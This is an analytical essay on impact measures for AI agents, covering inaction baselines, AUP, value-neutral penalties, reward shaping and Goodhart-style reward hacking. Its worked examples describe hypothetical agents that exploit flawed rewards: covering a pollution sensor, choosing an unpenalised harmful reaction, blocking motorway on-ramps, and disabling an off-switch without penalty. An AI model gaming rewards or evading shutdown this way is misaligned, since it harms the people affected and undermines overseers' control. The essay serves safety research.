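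Inaction rollouts can remove this profit by penalizing the agent when it opens the valve. Under Krakovna and colleagues' rollout formula with γ = 0.9, the open valve has a rollout value of 10 × (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 4.1, against 10 in the baseline, so the penalty for opening it is 5.9λ. Closing it at the last moment still earns 10λ, but five steps later, which discounts to 10λ × 0.9⁵, also 5.9λ, so the agent gains nothing from the cycle.

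This depends on whether the agent discounts its rewards and how long its rollouts are. Without discounting, the agent would receive a penalty of 5.9λ and a reward of 10λ, for a net gain of 4.1λ. A nine-step rollout would end before a flood that takes twelve steps, so opening the valve would again carry no penalty. A few steps later, the rollout would include the flood, and the agent could earn a reward for preventing it.

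The signed form's one advantage over the others is that it gives the agent a reason to clean up after itself. In the front-door example, with the stepwise baseline and rollouts, it credits the agent for closing the door before the wind knocks over the vase. The loss-only form gives no credit for saving the vase, and the absolute form penalises the agent for changing the outcome.

However, the agent also gets credit for preventing losses that people welcome. In the Sushi world, every goal that involves the dish loses value when the customer eats it. A signed penalty would reward the agent for taking the dish away, even though the inaction baseline was supposed to remove that incentive. Krakovna's later future-task method prevents this by giving no credit for doing better than the baseline. As Krakovna explained on AXRP, the agent earns reward for a possible future task only if a reference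 agent that had followed the baseline could complete it too. If the agent would finish first, it has to wait for the reference agent. This rule protects the customer's meal, but it also rules out any reward for capturing carbon that would otherwise have stayed in the air. To reward capturing the carbon but not taking the sushi, the measure needs to reflect that people want the sushi eaten and the carbon captured.

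### Can a measure do without human values?

Much of the early work aimed for a value-neutral measure, one that defines impact without referring to what people want. Filan suggested on AXRP that researchers hoped this would be easier. Designers add an impact penalty because they may have misjudged what people want. A penalty built from the same judgements can fail along with the reward function, so a value-neutral measure would also be safer in that respect.

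Filan doubted that side effects could be defined without reference to what people care about. A butterfly flapping its wings may change all the weather on Earth a year later, and nobody would call that a side effect worth preventing. An AI that deliberately steered a hurricane into a major city would also have changed the weather. Filan couldn't see any difference between the two cases except that people care about one of them.

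Krakovna agreed and credited the point to Rohin Shah, lead author on *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. Shah argues that it is hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe, and still leave the AI free enough to do useful work. The first two are easy to combine if the agent doesn't have to be useful. For example, if the task is worth at most 1 point and every action except doing nothing carries a penalty of 2, the agent never acts, so the measure is as safe as doing nothing and doesn't depend on human values.

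Shah gave the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. It would have been a catastrophe if people had cared enough about being better than machines at games. A neutral measure has to treat AlphaGo the same way whether or not people care about this, so it either forbids the program when it is harmless or permits it when it is disastrous. Shah offered this as a reason to expect a strong trade-off but did not claim to have proved it.

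*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that can reach its destination fastest by running through a shallow pool and kicking a bucket of water into it on the way. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can undo the damage by refilling the bucket from the pool. If somebody balanced the salts for an industrial process, undoing the damage takes a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath that someone's husband took before he died, nothing can undo the damage.

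Suppose that kicking the bucket lowers the value of three goals: by 0 for having some water in the bucket, by 4 for having the right salts and by 10 for having the original water. A neutral measure gives each goal a weight of ⅓, so the penalty is about 4.7. If the shortcut is worth 2 points and λ = 1, the robot goes around the bucket in all three cases, including the one where nobody would mind. Lowering λ to 0.4 reduces the penalty to about 1.9, and the robot then kicks the bucket in all three cases, including the widow's. No value of λ makes the robot treat the ordinary bucket and the widow's bucket differently.

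Alex Turner, *Conservative Agency*'s lead author, replied beneath the post that Armstrong had framed the problem wrongly. AUP was never meant to work out from the world what it means for people to be minimally affected. The robot would avoid kicking the bucket because doing so would change most auxiliary values, and Turner saw no real risk in that. Armstrong accepted this for the bucket example but not in general. He argued that nearly every action does irreparable harm according to some utility function, so an agent that avoided all such actions would do nothing. He added that in some situations people need the agent to do the equivalent of kicking the bucket.

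*World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, an essay from Turner's series *Reframing Impact*, holds that a physical difference is necessary but not sufficient for an event to have an impact. Turner, unlike Armstrong, sees the purpose of an impact measure as stopping an agent from catastrophically taking power away from people, so that they can still get the agent to do what they want. A measure that prevented such takeovers would be valuable even if it misjudged buckets. But it might do little for people living near the chemical plant, since two kilograms of toxic waste can hurt them without giving the agent any more power.

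Two other commenters tried to distinguish the buckets without asking what people want. Michael Cohen suggested that AUP would give a higher penalty where the contents were expensive to recreate, because for most goals the loss is about the cost of replacing them. This might work for the industrial water, but it fails for the bath water, which matters enormously to one person and hardly matters for most goals a designer might pick at random.

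Donald Hobson proposed judging significance by what happens later, for instance by how much energy the action predictably affects. A robot following this rule could shuffle cards but couldn't knowingly set off a hurricane, or tip a bucket if that would make a nuclear reactor explode. Armstrong answered that people's idea of "acceptably similar" doesn't follow physical quantities such as energy. Someone who just needs a liquid would accept tinted alcohol in place of the water, while the widow would accept no substitute. Hobson called his proposal a rough sketch and said he wouldn't be surprised if no version of it worked.

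Krakovna, commenting on the same post, thought the discussion of molecules and reversibility was a distraction. If the designer uses information about human preferences to choose AUP's auxiliary functions, then AUP isn't neutral, and Turner and Armstrong have nothing to disagree about. Without that information, the measure may penalize kicking a treasured bucket as much as kicking a worthless one. Armstrong called this an excellent summary. Turner found it cogent but still saw a deeper disagreement about what an impact measure needs to do.

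Krakovna's own answer was that a measure doesn't have to be neutral. The designer can use the penalty weight λ to express how much the task matters compared with the damage. If the robot is going to put out a fire at the other end of the pool, λ can be set low enough for the robot to go straight through the bucket. The designer can also weight the individual goals to express how much the water itself matters. In the numerical example, the penalty is 0 if all the weight is on having some water, so the robot kicks the ordinary bucket. With all the weight on the original water, the penalty rises to 10 and the robot walks around the widow's bucket.

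On AXRP, Krakovna added that values can enter through how the designer represents the world. If the robot's description of the room includes how full the bucket is but not which salts are in the water, no penalty can depend on the salts. Leaving them out saves the robot a pointless detour around the ordinary bucket, but lets it ruin the industrial process.

Krakovna's condition was that an impact measure should need less information about human preferences than learning people's values in general would. Armstrong accepted this. People with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact, so a measure should need only part of what they value. Two years later, on AXRP, Krakovna was not very certain that building preferences into an impact measure would be any easier than learning people's values in general. Even if it wasn't easier, a separate low-impact term might still make the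 agent's reward function easier for people to interpret.

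## What must the value functions get right?

If a designer includes human values in an impact measure, as Krakovna suggested, the penalty is only as good as the value functions that express those values. Lindner and colleagues wanted these functions to approximate R_env, the environmental reward, in every state. A set of functions can fail to do this in several ways.

### Features, signs and exchange rates

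The functions have to cover every feature people care about. If the designer of the chemical plant tracks the river and the air but forgets the groundwater, a reaction that poisons only the groundwater changes none of the tracked values. The system then receives no penalty for it at any λ.

Armstrong and Levinstein hoped to get coverage by using many features, as broad and diverse as possible, with none tied too directly to whether the AI is on. That rules out the AI's own electricity consumption, but the whole county's might work, since the AI's share could be lost in the noise. The definitions can be rough. For example, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as whatever signal comes out of one particular wire. They aimed to catch a powerful AI before it made sweeping changes, because an AI that already controlled the world could set the features to any values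 it liked. This can work even if nobody cares about the features themselves, but a plant that leaks two kilograms of toxic waste into the groundwater would hardly change any of them.

Each feature also needs the right sign, even if the summary function f treats gains and losses alike. Suppose a reward function gives 1 point for every step the vase is intact. With γ = 0.9, the intact room is worth 10 and the room with the broken vase is worth 0, so breaking the vase is a loss of 10. If the designer gets the sign wrong and rewards a broken vase, the broken room is worth 10, but the intact room is worth 9 because the robot can break the vase in one step. Breaking the vase is then a gain of 1. The penalty is a tenth of what it should be if f counts all changes, and zero if f counts only losses.

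The functions must also set how much a change in one feature counts relative to a change in another. *General alignment plus human values, or alignment via human values?*, a 2021 post by Armstrong, describes an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which shifts the orbits of the planets within a billion years. *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field by Naiff and Goel (2023), uses the case to show why a measure needs to reflect what people value. If the penalty depends on how much mass is moved, killing every human adds far less to it than moving a planet. As with the widow's bucket, no choice of λ corrects this.

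Designers can also set exchange rates by accident. If three of the tracked goals involve the vase and one involves the river, the vase counts three times, even if nobody chose to give it more weight.

The value of one feature can depend on another. Suppose a company keeps two copies of a database. Having both is worth 100, having either one is worth 98, and having neither is worth 0. A reward function that adds up a separate weight for each copy can't reproduce these numbers. With a weight of 2 per copy, losing both lowers the total by only 4 instead of 100. With a weight of 50, losing both correctly subtracts 100, but deleting one redundant copy subtracts 50 instead of 2, so the agent would keep the spare copy unless freeing the disk space were worth more than 50. The designer can fix this by adding a feature for "at least one copy survives", but only after noticing that the copies interact.

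Finally, the functions must be correct even in states nobody has observed. Suppose a designer observes that people in a building are happier at 21 °C than at 15 °C and adds one point per degree. The rule works over that range, but it gives 60 °C a score 39 points higher than 21 °C, even though nobody could live in the building at that temperature.

### Too many states to score

If n features can each be true or false, there are 2ⁿ possible states. The room with two vases had three such features, counting the robot's position, so it had eight states. A *linear* reward gives each feature one weight and adds them up, so it needs only n weights. Adding a term for every pair of features handles cases like the two database copies, but not interactions among three or more features.

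| Yes/no features | Weights in a linear reward | Possible pairs | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
| 300 | 300 | 44,850 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

Armstrong and Levinstein saw this growth as an advantage. With millions of features, the number of distinguishable worlds easily exceeds the number of particles in the reachable universe. An AI looking for a loophole has to satisfy all the constraints at once, which should get harder with each new feature. But their first measure depends only on whether the features have changed. A designer who wants to specify how good or bad each combination is has more work to do as the number of combinations grows.

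In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri take as axioms that the universe has practically infinitely many states, that people can assign calibrated values (ones that match what humans want) to only a small subset of them, and that ignoring the value of the rest can lead to catastrophe. They conclude that designers need some abstract way of assigning value to the world, using blanket statements that also protect the states nobody considered.

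The argument depends mostly on the second axiom, which Schimpf and Fluri support with intuition, not proof. The axiom doesn't follow from there being many states, because a short rule can score infinitely many of them. For example, someone who has never seen a particular vase still knows that its owner would mind if it broke. The main question is whether human preferences are structured enough for a manageable set of rules to capture them.

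Suppose every combination of 20 binary features is either acceptable or unacceptable, with no pattern. The designer would then have to supply 1,048,576 bits, one for each state. A person's choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need more than a million answers. If a linear rule were enough, the designer would need to specify only 20 weights.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that pursue a fixed objective which scores outcomes, not actions. They argue that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent brings about a catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractical amount of information about what the designer wants. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions.

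Their theorems don't transfer directly to impact penalties, because they assume that the objective is independent of how the environment works, given the designer's preferences. Impact penalties break that assumption, since the agent computes them from a baseline and from what it could still achieve in its particular environment. This gives some hope, because the environment supplies information that the designer would otherwise have to provide, but it doesn't supply how much worse it is to poison a river than to dent a carpet.

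### The right reward can give the wrong value

Suppose the designer manages to write R_env correctly. The penalty uses value functions, and computing them from a reward function also requires a model of how the world works and an assumption about who acts next.

Even with a correct reward function, an error in the robot's model of its environment can distort the measured side effect. Suppose the reward is 1 point for each step the vase is intact, and γ = 0.9. Breaking the vase should then lower the value from 10 to 0. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can glue the vase back together in one step, the computed value after the break is 9, so the measured loss is 1 instead of 10.

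Schimpf and Fluri point out that existing methods need a warm-up period in which the agent learns its value functions. If the agent learns them in a simulator, they may not fit the real world. If it learns them in the real world, nothing guarantees safety until it has finished learning.

The assumption about who acts next matters because value functions usually measure how well the best policy would achieve the goal in question. If the robot spills paint and could mop it up in one step, the value for the goal of a clean floor falls only from 10 to 9. That 9 is correct only if the robot mops, which its task doesn't reward. People care about what actually happens, so if neither the robot nor anyone else mops, the floor stays dirty and the true loss is 10.

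Other people's abilities can also differ from the agent's. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it around for its whole shift, long after it stops needing it. The agent loses none of its own abilities, but anyone else who needs the tool has to wait. Relative reachability and AUP measure what the *agent* can still do, so they can miss this kind of harm completely.

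Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead give the agent a probability distribution over other agents' value functions. The functions may belong to different people or represent different guesses about one person. When the agent finishes its task, it receives an extra reward based on the expected value it leaves to whoever acts next. In a cautious variant, each value counts only up to its level in the starting state, so the agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for making them better off. The researchers concede that this agent might still harm someone and do just enough good to make up for it, for instance by losing their hammer and leaving them extra nails. The method measures effects on the right people, but someone still has to supply the distribution.

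Designers can also confuse reward with value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, eating vegetables has value because of what it leads to, but is not rewarding in itself.

The distinction affects the penalty. Suppose a ripe apple is worth 10 points when someone eats it. A designer who thinks of an apple on the tree as "worth 10" might write a reward of 10 for every step it hangs there. With γ = 0.9, leaving it on the tree forever is worth 100, while eating it is worth 10. An agent that picked the apple for a hungry person would be penalized for a loss of 90. Under the correct reward, the apple is worth 9 on the tree, one step before someone eats it, and 10 when they eat it, so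 there is no loss.

Even a slight confusion can be serious. In Marklund and colleagues' smallest example, an agent waits in an ordinary state, passes through an unpleasant intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a valuable goal and returns to waiting. If the wait lasts 100 steps on average and the goal is worth 100 points, repeating this cycle earns just under 1 point per step. But if the reward function gives the intermediate state 5 points because it leads to the goal, the agent maximizes that reward by staying in the intermediate state forever. Under the true reward, this earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

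### Same behaviour, different penalties

A result from 1999 shows that, for an impact measure, a designer cannot confirm that a reward function is correct just by checking that its best policy is what people want.

*Reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, can backfire. In a 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a kind of extra reward that cannot change the best policy. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a *potential*, to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′.

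Over a whole path, the discounted extra rewards cancel almost completely:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't affect this term because it has already started in s₀. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the new value function as V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s).

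This is harmless if the agent only compares policies from the same state. A value-difference measure compares two *different* states, the baseline b and the actual state s:

V′(b) − V′(s) = [V(b) − V(s)] − [Φ(b) − Φ(s)]

In the earlier example, the flower goal is worth 10 with the vase intact and 0 with it broken. If Φ is 10 when the vase is intact and 0 when it is broken, the difference in value falls from 10 to 0 and the penalty disappears. If Φ is instead 20 when the vase is intact, the difference becomes −10, and breaking the vase looks like an improvement. The best policy for the flower goal is the same without Φ and with either version of it.

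Klassen notes that setting Φ equal to the original value function makes every state's new value zero, which makes learning easy. But if a designer reused the resulting reward function in a value-difference impact measure, no action could produce a penalty.

Designers who write rewards for states alone avoid most of this problem, because the shaping term usually depends on where the agent goes next. The problem returns when they infer the reward from behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that under two standard models of how imperfect agents choose, behaviour leaves the potential undetermined even with unlimited data. They call this ambiguity unproblematic for choosing a policy in the same environment, since all the remaining candidate rewards rank policies identically. However, a value-difference penalty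 requires more information than that ranking provides.

AUP's one-step penalty escapes, because it takes both action values in the same state:

Q′(s, a) − Q′(s, ∅) = [Q(s, a) − Φ(s)] − [Q(s, ∅) − Φ(s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)

But the normalising term SCALE is a sum of no-op values, not a difference, so the potentials don't cancel. In the earlier example, where an action lost the agent 20 of 200 points, potentials adding up to 100 would halve SCALE and double the ratio from 0.1 to 0.2. The designer can prevent this by dividing by the penalty of a mild reference action, which is also a difference between values in the same state, or by dropping SCALE, as the 2020 version of AUP does.

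Rollouts bring the problem back because they again compare different states. In the off-switch example from Turner and colleagues, the agent is on in one future and off in the other. One reward function for staying on gives 1 point per step. Another gives nothing for staying on and subtracts 249 points at the step when the agent goes off. With γ = 0.996, the two differ only by a potential of 250 while the agent is on. Under the first, disabling the switch changes the value by 250, as before. Under the second, being on and being off both have value 0, because an agent that is already off can't incur the deduction again, so disabling the switch carries no penalty.

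Skalse and Abate describe another ambiguity, which AUP's cancellation doesn't remove. Suppose someone slides a vase along a shelf and it falls half the time. A reward that gives 10 for that step if the vase survives and −10 if it falls averages 0, and so does the opposite reward, which gives −10 for survival and 10 for a fall. Nobody can tell the two rewards apart by watching, as long as the odds stay even. If a robot with a steadier grip keeps the vase safe nine times out of ten, the first reward averages 8 and the second averages −8. Skalse and Abate proved that if the environment's dynamics differ at all from those in which the behaviour took place, a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly can be as far from the true reward as their measure of distance allows.

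### Does the measure have to be right everywhere?

Naiff and Goel are more hopeful. They think learning what counts as impact may be easier than learning everything people value, because the measure doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. If people will tolerate an impact of up to ε, the agent should stay where d is below ε, so the measure has to be accurate there. Elsewhere, it only has to be accurate enough to steer the agent back. Overestimating impact is also safer than underestimating it, because it makes the agent less useful but not less safe.

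Suppose the impact limit ε is 5 and a toxic spill has a true impact of 40. A measure that scores the spill at 12 badly underestimates it, but an agent that never exceeds the limit will still avoid the spill. The measure only has to score the spill above 5, which is easier than scoring it accurately.

However, it requires a firm limit. With an ordinary penalty and λ = 1, an agent that could earn 20 points by causing the spill would cause it if the penalty were 12, but not if it were 40. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to cap the task reward so that the AI couldn't justify a huge impact with a huge gain.

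The harder problem is finding the edge of the safe region. The agent has only the measure's estimate of the impact, so if the measure scores the spill at 3, the agent treats it as safe and goes ahead. Every state with a true impact above 5 therefore has to score above 5, including states nobody anticipated. This requirement is weaker than the one Lindner and colleagues set, because the designer only needs to put each state on the correct side of the threshold, but it still applies to every state the agent can reach.

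Naiff and Goel suggest that rough proxies can help. People may not care about the moon for its own sake, but if it disappeared, things they do care about would change too. Naiff and Goel call a proxy good if a large change in it implies a large change in something that matters, which prevents false alarms. But safety depends on the converse, that at least one proxy changes whenever something important does. The moon alone would not meet this condition, because most disasters wouldn't affect it.

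They also expect people to agree more about impact than about value. Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland high-impact, though they would have disagreed about whether it was good. Where people do disagree about impact, a designer could count an act as high-impact if anyone considers it so. This errs on the side of caution, but it can rule out too many actions. If each of 1,000 people independently objected to 1 per cent of possible actions, only about one action in 23,000 would remain. Real objections overlap, so more actions would remain in practice.

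Naiff and Goel doubt that people could always tell when an agent had left the safe range, since the agent may foresee long-term effects that they don't. The range may also shift as the agent learns. They compare this to a person who loses their religious faith and no longer considers private blasphemy serious. An agent whose understanding of the world changes could likewise stop counting something as high-impact while the people around it still care about it. As of 2023, they knew of little research on how impact measures behave when that happens.

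## How does an error in the values become harmful behaviour?

Small mistakes in an auxiliary reward function can add up to large errors over time, and an agent that searches for the highest score tends to find those large errors.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the designer's version of an auxiliary reward function is never off by more than ε in any state. Whatever the agent does, its discounted total is then off by at most:

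ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

The same limit applies to the value of the best policy, even if the error changes which policy is best. The truly best policy's value is at most ε/(1 − γ) lower under the designer's reward function than under the true one, so the designer's optimal value is at most that far below the true optimal value. Swapping the two reward functions gives the same limit in the other direction. A penalty subtracts one value from another, and their errors can have opposite signs, so the difference can be off by as much as 2ε/(1 − γ).

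Turner and colleagues ran their AUP experiments with γ = 0.996, auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, and a task reward of 1. If ε is 0.01, a value can be off by 2.5 and the difference between two values by 5, which is five times the task reward. They used thirty auxiliary functions, so the sum of the differences could be off by 150.

These are worst cases, but an ordinary mistake can produce them. Suppose an intact vase is worth 0.02 per step and a broken one is worth 0, but the designer's function assigns 0.01 to both, an error of only 0.01 in each state. When the vase breaks, the true value falls from 5 to 0 while the designer's value stays at 2.5, so the penalty includes none of the loss.

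Normalising the penalty cancels a scale that all the auxiliary functions share, but it doesn't correct errors like this one. If each auxiliary goal is worth 250 after a no-op, dividing by SCALE shrinks an error of 5 to 0.02, but it shrinks real harm by the same factor. Suppose a goal gives 1 point for every step in which a fire exit is clear. Blocking the exit for four steps lowers the goal's value by about 4. An error of 5 can hide that completely, and a measured penalty of 0 stays 0 after division. Normalisation therefore doesn't help detect damage that is serious but brief or local. Damage that wipes out most of a goal's value still shows up because it is much larger than the error.

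A larger error in one state can hide harm in many others. Suppose an auxiliary function gives 0.8 per step for a clean river and 0 for a polluted one, but a fault makes it give 1 per step whenever something covers the pollution sensor. Permanently polluting the river should lower the value from 200 to 0. Under the faulty function, the best policy is to cover the sensor, which is worth about 249 whether the river is clean or polluted, so pollution changes the value by less than 1. This happens even if the agent never covers the sensor, as long as it could.

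The bound also assumes that errors are small everywhere. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan found in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that in many realistic cases a reward function differs from the true one by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. For example, if the designer forgot to include a harm, the error is as large as the harm.

### A third reaction at the plant

At the chemical plant, reaction A scored −30 and the harmless reaction B scored 10 under a penalty on toxic waste. A third reaction, C, yields 11 points of product and releases a compound that does 60 points of harm, but the designer's value functions assign the compound no value. C therefore scores 11 and the system runs it, although its true value is 11 − 60 = −49, lower than A's.

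The penalty rules out the reactions whose harm it counts, and the system then runs the most productive of the rest, whether or not that reaction is harmful. It can therefore choose a harmful reaction without looking for gaps in the values.

Having more reactions to choose from can make this worse. Suppose B is the best harmless reaction that chemistry allows, so any reaction with a higher score must do some harm that the values leave out. If each new reaction has a 1 per cent chance of scoring higher than B, the probability that the system will run a harmful one is 10 per cent after ten new reactions, 63 per cent after a hundred and 99 per cent after five hundred.

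This depends on harmless improvements running out. If harmless reactions had the same spread of yields as those with missed harms, and missed harms affected 1 per cent of the unpenalised reactions, the highest-yielding reaction would be harmful 1 per cent of the time, however many unpenalised reactions there were. The plant is probably closer to the case where harmless improvements run out, because doing harm often saves money. For example, venting a gas is cheaper than trapping it.

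*Goodhart's law* says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) separates several ways in which this happens. One is through random error in the estimates. If ten reactions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the top score is about 1.5 too high on average. With a thousand reactions, it is about 3.2 too high. The winner is worse than its score suggests, but choosing it does no damage because it is as good as the others. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes into a range where the measure no longer tracks the goal, and weak optimisation may give no sign of the problem. Reaction C fits this description, since a designer who tested the values only on A and B would find no errors.

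Several papers model the score as true worth plus error and examine what happens as the score gets very high. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution, but possibly a strong one when extreme errors are more common. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation remains useful if extreme values are more common in the true worth than in the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors become relatively more common.

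Another difficulty with an impact penalty is that its error is not independent of the true worth. The 60 points of missed harm are the error in C's score, and they also lower C's true worth. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proved that independent errors without heavy tails don't lead to overoptimisation. Earlier experiments had nevertheless found overoptimisation with reward models whose errors looked light-tailed, and the paper suggests that dependence between error and true worth explains it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption. They found that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect when both tails are light, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They also constructed an example with a heavy-tailed error and a light-tailed goal in which overoptimisation occurs. Missed harms could well have a heavy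 tail, since a rare industrial accident can do thousands of times the damage of an ordinary leak.

Underestimating a harm can matter even if the best option still scores highest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy gradient training, which gradually makes well-rewarded outputs more probable. Giving a bad output a higher reward than the best one can lead to reward hacking, as with C. But training can also stall near a bad output with a middling reward, if that output starts out more probable than the best one. Suppose the designer's values include only part of the harm from a reaction D, so D scores 8. B still scores higher, at 10, but a system that starts out running D most of the time may take a long time to switch.

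### When an omission is bound to end badly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives conditions under which leaving something out of an objective must eventually make people worse off. In its model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them, but limited resources prevent them from all being high at once. The robot's objective includes fewer than L attributes, and the robot keeps improving that objective for as long as it can.

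One example is a system that recommends online content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If they start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, the total is 16. A system that maximises only a proxy, revenue plus engagement, takes resources from the other two until both reach 0. Revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1. On the way, the total could have risen as high as 20, with all four at 5, so early results would have looked good. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this pattern, in which pursuing the proxy helps up to a threshold and then hurts, "Goodharting".

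Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the process settles at all, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible level. This holds for any continuous objective that rises with each attribute it mentions. Their main theorem states when the person's utility ends below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the objective mentions. It has two conditions:

- For every level of utility u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.
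- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

Conversely, without the boundedness condition, there is at least one objective for which collapse is not guaranteed. The condition holds, for example, if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least a fixed amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero.

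The paper also makes a good theoretical case for limiting impact. Suppose the robot must keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting level, and its objective is the person's utility with those attributes held fixed. Any gain in the objective is then an equal gain in utility. With diversity and well-being held at 6, revenue and engagement can rise to 3.7 each, which brings the total to 19.5, close to the best possible 20.

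An imperfect penalty protects only the attributes it covers. If it holds diversity at 6 but omits well-being, the system drives well-being to 0 and ends with a total of 17.3. That is better than the 14.1 it reaches with no penalty, and better than the starting point, but only because well-being can't fall below 0 in this example. If the omitted attribute could fall much further, and kept freeing resources as it fell, the person could lose far more than the task gained.

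The main theorem doesn't apply directly to such a penalty, because it requires an objective that rises with every attribute it mentions, and a penalty on all changes doesn't meet that condition. But the reason the missed attribute ends at its minimum still applies. As long as the system can lower well-being to free resources for something that raises its reward, it has not reached its highest-reward state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledged that it is hard to make a robot leave a large, unknown set of attributes unchanged.

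### Almost any two reward functions disagree somewhere

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result depends on how the world allocates resources, but in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved one that applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions. They call two reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Ties don't count as disagreements.

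Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. If the designer rewards only the attic, the pair of true and designed rewards is hackable. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point from the designer and cleaning only the other two rooms earns 0, though their true values are 1 and 2. If the designer rewards the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, provided the robot makes an all-or-nothing choice about each room, because no set of rooms has a higher designed reward but a lower true value than another set.

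That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 under both reward functions. A robot that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 under the designer's function and 1 under the true one, so the two functions rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is general. If the available policies include an *open set*, roughly a policy together with all small variations on it, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one gives every policy the same score. This applies to the set of all policies whose choices depend only on the current state. It also applies to the policies within any fixed distance of the best score, so considering only good policies doesn't help. If the robot has only a finite set of policies, such as those that never randomise,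 there is always an imperfect reward function that is unhackable and doesn't give every policy the same score, but the designer still has to find it.

The theorem covers AUP with the one-step penalty, since its penalised reward depends only on the state and the action. Adding a penalty therefore can't make a reward function unhackable unless the penalised reward ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, and a designer who could achieve this wouldn't need an impact measure. Limiting the agent to policies with a low average measured impact usually doesn't avoid the problem either, because a policy well within the limit stays within it after small changes.

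The result proves only that a misranked pair of policies exists. It does not show that training will lead from the better policy to the worse one, or that the difference between them is large. The definition of hackability also covers cases where a policy scores badly but does great good. For example, an agent that captured carbon despite a penalty on change would count as evidence of hackability, though nobody would object to what it did. Skalse and colleagues called their definition "arguably too strict" and noted that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across a solution to climate change.

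### Staying where the values are reliable

Laidlaw and colleagues count a failure as reward hacking only if it leaves people worse off than before. They start from a *base policy*, such as the way people drive today. A reward function is a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

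In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, self-driving cars join human drivers on a motorway, and the designer rewards average speed as a proxy for short commutes. In ordinary traffic, a higher average speed means shorter commutes. But the trained cars block the on-ramps, which keeps the motorway flowing freely and leaves the drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on what optimising a proxy does to the true reward:

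true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

The gains in true and proxy reward are both measured relative to the base policy, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. χ² measures how differently the agent and the base policy distribute their time over states and actions. If the agent always takes an option that the base policy takes a fraction q of the time, χ² = 1/q − 1. This is 1 for an option the base policy takes half the time and 999 for one it takes once in a thousand times. The theorem applies only if the agent does nothing that the base policy never does.

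Suppose the plant's operators run A and B equally often and C once in a thousand times. The designer's scores for A, B and C are −30, 10 and 11, and the true scores are −30, 10 and −49. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.996 because C is so rare. For a system that always runs B, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 18 points over the operators' average, and the true gain is 20. For a system that always runs C, the theorem guarantees only that the loss is no more than 39 points, and the true loss is almost exactly that.

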